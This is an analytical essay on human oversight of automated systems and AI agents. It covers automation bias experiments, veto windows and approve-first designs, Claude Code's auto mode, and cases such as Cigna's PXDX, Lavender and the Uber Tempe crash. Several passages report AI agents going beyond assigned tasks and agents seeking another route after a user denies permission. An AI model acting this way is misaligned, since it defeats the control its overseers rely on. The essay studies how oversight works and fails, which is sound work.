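Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested part of this on 80 students. Each spent a little over an hour on simulated flights, keeping a target centered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. When a gauge went into the red, the student had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge reset itself.

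The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed it.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They still failed to check it, so blind trust does not explain this result. Students who used the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Automation can therefore improve the overall result while making people much worse at catching the machine's failures, which are the only cases where a veto is useful.

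The participants in that experiment were students using a joystick in the 1990s. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 36 people who knew the programming language Python and were supervising an AI coding agent. The agent wrote six short pieces of code for each person. Two were correct, two had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could move on whenever they were satisfied.

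Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking supervisors whether they are sure would have caught few of the mistakes. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for the ones they missed. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

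Another result fits Bainbridge's argument. Participants caught a silent defect half the time (12 of 24) when it came straight after a task with failing checks, but only once in 11 tries when one correct task came in between. If a single success can undo the effect of a failure, months of successes should make supervisors much less likely to catch a defect. But the groups are tiny, and participants overall did no better on silent defects after seeing a visible failure (40%) than before (39%), so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

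Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an improved view of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines manipulative website design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people did some online tasks themselves and watched recordings of an AI agent called Operator doing others. Participants signaled approval by letting the recording play on and disagreement by skipping it. Because silence counted as approval, the experiment is one of the closest matches to a veto window.

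People avoided most of the manipulative designs more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. This doesn't show that they supervised well, because Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs without any help. For those 11, the avoidance rate under supervision was between 91% and 100%. On the other five, Operator had stopped in earlier tests to ask the user what to do, so the outcome depended on the person. The rates for those were 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%. Each rate is based on about a dozen people, so the exact values are imprecise. The researchers also observed that supervisors' attention narrowed to the path the agent was taking, which made them less aware of the manipulation around it.

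### Approve-first against execute-unless-vetoed

Aviation researchers use "management by consent" for automation that acts only after the pilot approves, and "management by exception" for automation that acts unless the pilot vetoes it. Pilots strongly prefer consent, and the most common reason they gave in *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, was control. Their preference shifted toward exception when they imagined high workload or time pressure, which is when they would have the least time to check the automation.

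Requiring a supervisor's consent does not ensure that the supervisor has evaluated the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the instructions from air traffic control or in the way the automation carried them out. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

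Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that extra actions are hard to spot because pilots of highly automated planes tend to check only that what they asked for is happening. If a pilot switches to a different landing runway, for example, some flight computers also delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach. In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the display overlooked the error on it because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

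Automating a step can make human supervisors less likely to catch errors. Olson describes a 1999 experiment with a system that loaded instructions from air traffic control into the plane's computers automatically. Pilots who used it no longer had to read the numbers to enter them by hand, and they knew less about what the plane was doing. When an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above the plane's current one, they were less likely to notice, and when the plane began to climb, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot.

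The argument for letting a system act unless a supervisor vetoes it is that this is faster. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern tested a veto window with six licensed pilots, who each flew a simulated drone through busy airspace near Los Angeles. On some flights, when a collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb or descend, the pilots had five seconds to accept or reject an automatic change of altitude. If they did nothing, the drone made the change. On other flights, they had to enter the change themselves.

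Pilots responded in 3.45 seconds on average with the veto window. Entering a new altitude by hand took them 10.75 seconds with the ordinary method and 12.20 seconds with a control meant to be quicker, so only the window met the five-second standard for crewed aircraft. Pilots correctly followed 90% of the instructions with the window, 74% with the ordinary method and 64% with the other control. They also rated the physical effort lower with the window than with the ordinary method.

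The automatic change was always correct in Kenny and Fern's experiment, so it measured how quickly people answer a prompt but not how well they judge it. The average response time of 3.45 seconds was also capped, because the box closed after five seconds. Pilots left about 4% of the prompts unanswered, which was harmless in this setting because the default was the safe action. When failing to maneuver would cause a collision, a veto window that carries out the right maneuver by default is a good design, even if the pilot makes no decision.

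Trials with AI agents do include wrong actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day's worth of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven that went too far. A third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

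| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model filters first | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action, after adjustment for other differences. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but when the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Their "allow" rules were therefore not the main reason for the difference. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that, and some of the rule-writers joined later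 without random assignment. All three groups felt about equally in control.

Some of the errors counted in this experiment are also debatable. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. If that call is excluded, the group that had to approve every action blocked 68% of the overreach instead of 60%.

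Yan's experiment had no version in which an action went ahead after a few seconds of silence. An "allow" rule is the closest equivalent, since it lets actions run without a fresh decision, but it gives the supervisor no last chance to object. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The choice of method had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions people faced than on whether they corrected them. People faced fewer problematic actions when the agent worked from a plan, but the plan helped them much less in stopping those that still occurred. Companies that want fewer accidents may therefore gain more by changing what reaches the supervisor than by adding more ways to intervene.

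Approving every action in advance is slow, but a few approvals at the right points can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people corrected an agent's mistakes during tasks with many steps. Asking them for confirmation at well-chosen points, instead of only at the end, cut the time per task by 13.5%, because they caught errors before the agent had built on them.

### Accountability

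If people miss errors partly because they don't bother to check, expecting to answer for the result should help them catch more. This is the best argument for using blame as a means of control, and it has experimental support. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance.

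The coding experiment also offers some indirect support. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They may have become more careful after learning that someone checks the work and that their own had failed. But they had also had more practice by then, and Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that didn't see the results, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

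Professional pilots responded differently from the people in the 2000 study. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated planes fly simulated flights with opportunities for the same kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable performed better, whichever group they were in. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also describes its results in terms of people who saw themselves as accountable.

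Feeling accountable might make people check more carefully, or careful people might be more likely to feel accountable. Either way, the experimenters could not produce the benefit in pilots by imposing accountability from outside, which is all an employer or a court can do. One plausible reason is that airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instructions add little. If so, the threat of blame may work best on people who have not felt it before, which would exclude a grid operator with years in the job. Most earlier findings concern people dealing with other people, and Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, considers it unclear how far they apply to people working with machines.

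Accountability probably also helps little when the veto window is very short, because careful checking takes time. The programmers spent almost twice as long on the defects they fixed. Suppose that accountability raises the share of errors a supervisor recognizes from 50% to 75%. If the supervisor can finish checking 60% of the bad actions before the window closes, the share of bad actions stopped rises from 30% to 45%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the supervisor can finish checking only 5%, the share rises from 2.5% to 3.75%, a gain of 1.25 points.

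Accountability could still improve what supervisors do before the veto window opens, if the company gives them time to prepare and acts on their complaints.

Fear of blame could also lead supervisors to press Stop whenever they are unsure. This would prevent many bad actions even when no one recognized them as bad, but it would also stop many good ones, and the company would in effect have an approve-first system with an overworked approver. The blame experiments suggest that most supervisors would instead tend to let actions proceed when unsure, since people also blame a supervisor who wrongly overrides a machine.

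Olson says operators are in a "double bind" when they are responsible for a system but lack the authority to take every action they need. He reports that separating responsibility from authority leads to poor performance in many fields. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly write that overseers can intervene only if they have the understanding to recognize when action is necessary and the control to carry it out. They warn that responsibility without these creates an illusion of human control. Blame can motivate people to use the understanding and control they have, but it doesn't give them more of either.

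### The 28% example with measured values

In the hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 actions were bad. The supervisor reviewed 28% of all the actions, including 14 of the bad ones, and recognized half of those 14, so the supervisor stopped seven bad actions. Measured recognition rates can replace the assumed rate of 50%.

| Source of the rate | Bad actions recognized | Stopped if the supervisor reviews everything | Stopped if the supervisor reviews 28% |
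|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 50% | 25 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | 28% | 14 | 4 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | 51% | 26 | 7 |
| Skitka, wrong recommendations | 35% | 17 | 5 |
| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 30 | 8 |

(The 28% in the second row matches the share of actions reviewed only by coincidence.)

With measured values, the veto stops between four and eight of the 50 bad actions, so the original figure of seven was toward the high end. Under approve-first, the 36 bad actions that nobody reviewed would also be stopped, for a total of between 40 and 44. Changing the default would therefore stop 36 more bad actions, compared with four more from replacing the worst supervisor in the table with the best.

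These rates come from very different tasks. The programmers had no deadline, so a ten-second window would presumably lower their rates. Skitka's students had to press a button to follow the bad advice, so their task was closer to approve-first than to a veto. None of the experiments measured the other input, the share of actions that the supervisor gets to in time (28%). That share depends on the length of the window and the number of actions per hour, so each company would have to measure it on its own systems.

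The assumption that the invented supervisor never stopped a good action by mistake was also too optimistic. In Yan's experiment, people asked to review every action blocked 5.9% of the actions their tasks required. At that rate, a supervisor who reviews 266 good actions and 14 bad ones would stop about 16 good actions along with eight bad ones. The veto would then be worth having only if a bad action does at least about twice as much harm as a good action does good. That is very likely true in a power grid or a hospital, but it may not be for a shopping assistant.

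### Months of duty and the cost of stopping

Experimenters make the machine fail often so that they have enough errors to count. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day went too far. The coding agent got four of every six tasks wrong, and Skitka's aid failed 12 times in a little over an hour. By contrast, Patriot crews in 2003 shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 friendly flights. People who have just seen a machine fail, or who suspect that an experiment is about errors, are probably more alert than an operator who has worked dozens of quiet night shifts in a row, so the rates at which people catch errors in the laboratory are likely to be too high.

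The experiments may underestimate how often real supervisors would catch a bad proposal. Students and paid volunteers have little training and nothing at stake, while a veteran operator might notice at once that a proposal looks odd. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers suggests that expertise matters a lot. But if Bainbridge is right, operators lose this kind of expertise when the machine does the work, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect that loss.

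Participants in these experiments also don't have to explain a veto to a manager, and turning down a simulated lounge pass has no consequences for them. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, came closer to real working conditions. They asked air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve incidents in a planned system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The controllers liked the idea of stepping in early, but it was hard to do with their other work and hard to justify because it reduced the number of aircraft the airspace could handle. Stepping in late was just as difficult.

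A supervisor who uses a veto early usually has to act on a suspicion. If the veto works, no accident happens to confirm the suspicion, and the supervisor still has to account for the delay. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents, recommends that organizations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to make intervention meaningful. Authority has to include permission to be wrong. If an operator's last three stops turned out to be unnecessary and the shift manager complained about each one, the operator can still stop the system but may well wait longer before doing so again.

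## Records from systems in use

Laboratories can't easily reproduce months of quiet shifts or a manager who complains every time a supervisor stops the system. Companies and armies have records of supervisors working under those conditions, and some of these records have become public. Their main weakness is that they seldom show which decisions were wrong.

The best-known figures also come from approve-first systems, so they are only indirect evidence about veto windows. But they show how little work an approval can involve.

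### Doctors who sign denials

The American health insurer Cigna has a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." It checks the test or treatment on a claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis, and flags mismatches for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims go to Cigna's medical directors for a signature. According to internal records described by ProPublica, these doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

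At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions would take about 100 hours. But doctors may not have looked at any one claim for 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches, taking about ten seconds to sign 50.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PXDX, Cigna calls the average inaccurate and says that doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

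Cigna's monthly scorecards allow a rough check that doesn't rely on the disputed figure. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which had about 40 working days. Even working on nothing else for eight hours a day, the director would have had less than ten seconds per claim. That is too little time to read a patient's file, though it may be enough to confirm that a diagnosis isn't on a list.

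Whether this is too little time depends on the doctor's job. Software can compare a code with a list, so a doctor who only repeats the comparison adds almost nothing, but a doctor who is supposed to judge whether a patient needed a test has to know something about that patient. ProPublica describes a man with bone pain whose blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the records overturned the decision seven months after the test. A single case chosen by journalists can't show how often PXDX was wrong.

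It is also unclear how many of the flagged claims the doctors decided to pay. Appeals could provide some evidence of mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, or about 15,000 out of 300,000. For the patient, a denial works much like a veto window, because it stands unless the patient objects. But not appealing is poor evidence that a patient agreed with the denial. Former employees say that Cigna knew many people would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble of appealing.

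Doctors who reviewed files more carefully could get into trouble for it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, a former medical director, caught files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient, although her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation. Day fixed the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She says managers responded to this kind of care by warning her to work faster or risk being fired. Although nurses, not an automated system, had prepared these files, the case shows how an employer can leave a reviewer's formal authority intact while making it risky to use.

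### Targets in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. Fortune (2024) reports that the military had previously allowed assassinations only after thoroughly assessing the target and establishing that he was a senior Hamas operative. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that officers had received sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

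The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from this investigation. Longreads (2024) quotes an anonymous source from it who said they would normally spend about that long before authorizing a bombing. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., possibly the same person, who said the check took "just a few seconds." These firsthand accounts are valuable, but they do not give an average across officers.

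The officers used that time to check that the target was male, and this matters more than how long they took. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the +972 investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%, with mistakes such as marking a man who had the same name as a Hamas member or somebody who had inherited a phone number. Officers could have spent ten minutes on each check and still missed most errors of this kind, because a man who shares a militant's name would pass it.

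The Israeli military says that Lavender's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Formally, that can be true even if the humans approve nearly everything. The statement also attributes the decisions to humans in general, without identifying an officer who had the time and information to make them well.

Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a military AI system supplied by the company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war on Iran. That is an average of one strike every 86 seconds or less. This figure is the average gap between strikes and doesn't measure how long a human had to review each target.

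If one team had reviewed all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, it could have spent at most 86 seconds on each. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent up to 72 minutes on each. Planners may also have vetted many of the targets before the war began, or approved several together. Calculating the review time would require knowing how many people reviewed targets, when they started and what else they were doing. The Cigna scorecards are more informative about review time because they give the output of individual doctors.

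A fast pace can still be dangerous, and one of the strikes in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so it is too early to know whether an individual reviewer will be blamed.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

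Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can write software and run commands on a user's computer. It originally asked permission by default before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate of 97% could come from excellent supervision or from almost none. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 requests, 30 are dangerous:

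| | Careful supervisor | Supervisor who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Dangerous requests rejected, out of 30 | 30 | About 1 |
| Safe requests rejected | 0 | About 29 |

The approval rate can't distinguish them because it doesn't depend on which requests were dangerous.

The 97% also covers only the requests that users still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. The figure therefore partly excludes some of the least patient supervisors.

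*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the human decided and what happened. These records should expose many bad approvals but not bad rejections, because a rejected action never happens. To find those, a company could run the rejected actions in a harmless copy of the system, or have an expert judge a random sample of approved and rejected requests without knowing which were which.

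Researchers can also plant errors. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior was being measured. During each session, one permission request was replaced on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%). An automated check by a separate AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), so using both would have stopped 943.

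Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

Anthropic published these results to explain a change to its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files were at risk would presumably look harder. Even so, the 13.6% figure is far better evidence of weak supervision than the 97% approval rate, because everyone who approved the planted command made a mistake.

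Users are less passive when Claude Code presents a plan for a task, rejecting it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections surely reflect taste rather than concern about danger, but they suggest that people engage with a decision when they understand what it is about. A plan describes what the agent would do, which users can compare with what they want, whereas a permission request may show only a line of code.

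This difference also appears in reports of failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off approval requests to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of problems, it can't show how often such approvals cause no harm.

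Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The paper argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It also describes agents looking for another way to reach their goal after a user denies them permission. A supervisor who vetoes one command may therefore have to recognize and veto the alternatives as well.

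An approval stays in the log, whatever the reason for it. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, people who had written their own rules allowed 148 actions that went beyond their tasks. They personally approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. An investigator reading that log would find that a person had approved about 90% of these actions.

### Moving the human out of the approval step

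Anthropic responded to these findings by changing the default. It introduced "auto mode" as an option in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to all users in July. From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The rest go ahead without the user's approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

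In effect, Anthropic replaced a system in which actions needed approval first with one in which they go ahead unless vetoed, and it gave the routine veto to software. It still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was in all sessions.

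Amazon takes a similar view of repeated approvals. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer there, told The Register that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Brandwine spoke from experience and gave no measurements, but the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits his account.

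AWS, which sells AI agents, warns that when people must approve everything, approval becomes reflexive, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail." This is close to Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone. AWS would keep human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions, and let agents earn more freedom on particular kinds of task.

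Brandwine would instead hold the person who deployed the agent responsible, even if they did not approve each step. Amazon's logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee, rather than recording the action as the employee's own. Holding that person responsible is fairer than blaming a tired reviewer if the employee chose the task, set the agent's permissions and had time to think about both. It is less fair if a manager told the employee to use the agent and somebody else configured it. Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after outages linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

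There is less evidence about how people supervise agents that run until interrupted. According to The Decoder's account of a usage study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. People may be learning to watch the work as a whole instead of checking every step. But users also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, so an interruption isn't necessarily a caught mistake. Nobody can tell how many of the interruptions were useful without knowing what the agent would have done next.

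### An override that works

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in F-16 fighter jets in 2014. The system continually compares the plane's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the plane upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out during a hard turn, and the system pulled the jet out of a dive in time to avoid a crash.

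This system acts unless vetoed, and it makes sense even though the veto window is far shorter than ten seconds. A pilot who is awake and flying low on purpose already knows that and can override without looking anything up. If the pilot does nothing, he or she may well be unconscious, which is when the automatic action is most needed. An unnecessary climb usually does little harm compared with hitting a mountain.

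The designers also kept unnecessary climbs rare by making the system wait until almost the last moment when it can still save the plane. An alert pilot would normally have acted by then. Pilots therefore have little reason to make a habit of overriding it, as nurses do with false alarms.

The grid operator's veto window has almost none of these features. An operator who doesn't respond is usually busy, cutting power by mistake can injure someone, and even a minute would be too short to find out what the line feeds.

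The collision system's successes, though, are mostly evidence for the automatic recovery rather than the override. A disoriented pilot might override a correct recovery. Measuring the override's value would require counting how often pilots used it and how often they were right.

### Oversight on paper

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a human to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials must be free to depart from the machine's recommendation, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful."

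Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the research suggests they mostly can't. The policies also do harm by legitimizing flawed tools. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and the vendor avoid answering for the tool. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review.

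More evidence supports the claim about people's abilities than the claim about legitimacy. Testing the claim about legitimacy would require knowing whether agencies would have rejected these tools without the promise of human review, which can't be learned from a survey of policies. Green's proposal is attractive even if agencies would have adopted the tools anyway, because an agency that had to plant errors before introducing a system would learn whether its reviewers could catch them.

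Cigna's case fits Green's argument only partly. A promise of human review can make a bad system look respectable, but it can also make the system's owner easier to hold to account later. PXDX produced denials with a doctor's signature, as the rules seemed to require, and a former executive says the company's lawyers approved the idea. But the same requirement gave patients grounds to sue. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna's own terms called for a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary.

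### Evidence of intent and evidence of effect

The records support the claim that the review was superficial much better than the claim that the company put a human there to take the blame.

| System | Decisions | Time per decision | Share stopped by humans | Who was named or blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PXDX | Over 300,000 denials in two months | 1.2 seconds on average (disputed) | Unknown | Doctors on the letters, Cigna in the lawsuit |
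| Lavender | Tens of thousands of people marked | About 20 seconds, by one account | Unknown | Humans in general, according to the military |
| Maven | Over 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Unknown | Unknown | Intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, in press reports about one strike |
| Claude Code, permission requests | Dozens or hundreds a day | Unknown | 3% of requests, 13.6% of planted dangers | The user, in the log |

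Showing intent would require a document or a witness explaining that an organization kept a human in the process because that person would take the blame. The motive on record at Cigna is money. ProPublica describes a 2014 presentation estimating that adding a nerve test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that having doctors review each denial manually would be an "administrative hassle." The signatures were apparently a cheap way to satisfy the law. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that Cigna wanted its doctors to take the blame.

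Elish argues that blame can shift without anyone intending it, so an organization may have shifted blame even if no such document exists. Evidence of a shift would be supervisors taking more blame than their control warrants. The evidence from Cigna is mixed. The doctors' names were on the letters that patients received, and ProPublica published the names of three who had signed tens of thousands of denials each. But the patients' lawsuit is against Cigna and names no doctor as a defendant. Most of the legal pressure fell on Cigna, even though the doctors' supervision was almost entirely nominal.

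The AWS warning is evidence that a major company foresees reviewers being blamed, but AWS gives no examples. The Next Web reports that IBM has used the phrase "liability laundering" for much the same worry. Neither statement shows that anyone intended to shift blame onto reviewers.

The Cigna lawsuit may provide better evidence of intent than journalists could obtain. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), by August the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its employees under oath. If anyone at Cigna wrote down why the denials needed a doctor's name, the patients' lawyers may already have that record.

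## Who pays in court, and what liability rules reward

A lawsuit like the one over PXDX determines who must compensate the people harmed, but punishment is decided separately, in a prosecution. After an accident, a supervisor may therefore be punished for a failure that the company pays for.

| Case | Person at the controls | Company | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Three years' probation | Not charged; settled with the family | Closed |
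| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault; owes about $243 million | Tesla's appeal pending |
| *Mendoza v. Tesla* | Died in the crash | Confidential settlement | Closed |
| Air France 447 | Died in the crash | Airbus and Air France convicted and fined €225,000 each | Both companies said they would appeal |

### Why prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber

The Tempe crash happened in Maricopa County, Arizona, but the county attorney's office there had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County, whose attorney, Sheila Polk, decided in March 2019 not to charge the company. Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She declined to elaborate when asked, according to *Why Wasn't Uber Charged in a Fatal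 Self-Driving Car Crash?* (Marshall, 2020), so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or only that she couldn't prove one.

Her letter is more specific about the operator. She recommends an expert analysis of the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" at that speed and in that light. An investigator has to find this out to apply the control condition. She doesn't ask a similar question about Uber's managers, such as what they should have expected when they cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

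The decision to clear Uber also removed Maricopa County's conflict of interest, so the operator's case went back there. Different offices therefore decided whether to charge the company and its employee. In 2020, Maricopa County charged the operator with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15.

The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that the conviction can become a misdemeanor if they complete the probation. The operator's lawyers disputed part of the prosecution's account, saying that the operator had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on a second phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put only one person in the car, which made a crash "not a question of if but when."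 The prosecutor replied that the operator had "one job and one job only." Because of the plea, no jury weighed these arguments.

Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Marshall interviewed, suggests that charging the driver was more practical because jurors already understand distracted driving. A case against Uber would have required prosecutors to explain how its software worked and what the company did wrong. Calo was speaking as an outsider about prosecutors in general, so his view is not evidence of Polk's reasons. If he is right, an operator can face charges because the evidence against them is easier to explain, even when a company's failings are just as serious.

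*The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Stamp, 2024) argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide, since Arizona's legislators and courts have consistently supported criminal penalties for companies in such cases. Arizona's criminal code makes a company guilty of an offense if its directors or senior managers "recklessly tolerated" the conduct. Uber rarely checked whether its operators were using phones, but it had fired or retrained those it caught, and its lawyers would surely have used this in its defense. A conviction was far from certain, but the case was strong enough that prosecutors owed an explanation for not bringing it.

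Uber settled with the victim's family just over a week after the crash, for an undisclosed amount. Morgan pointed out at the time, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, that dropping the criminal case would not free Uber from every form of legal liability. The operator was therefore a crumple zone for Uber only in the criminal courts, if at all.

### Tesla and its customers

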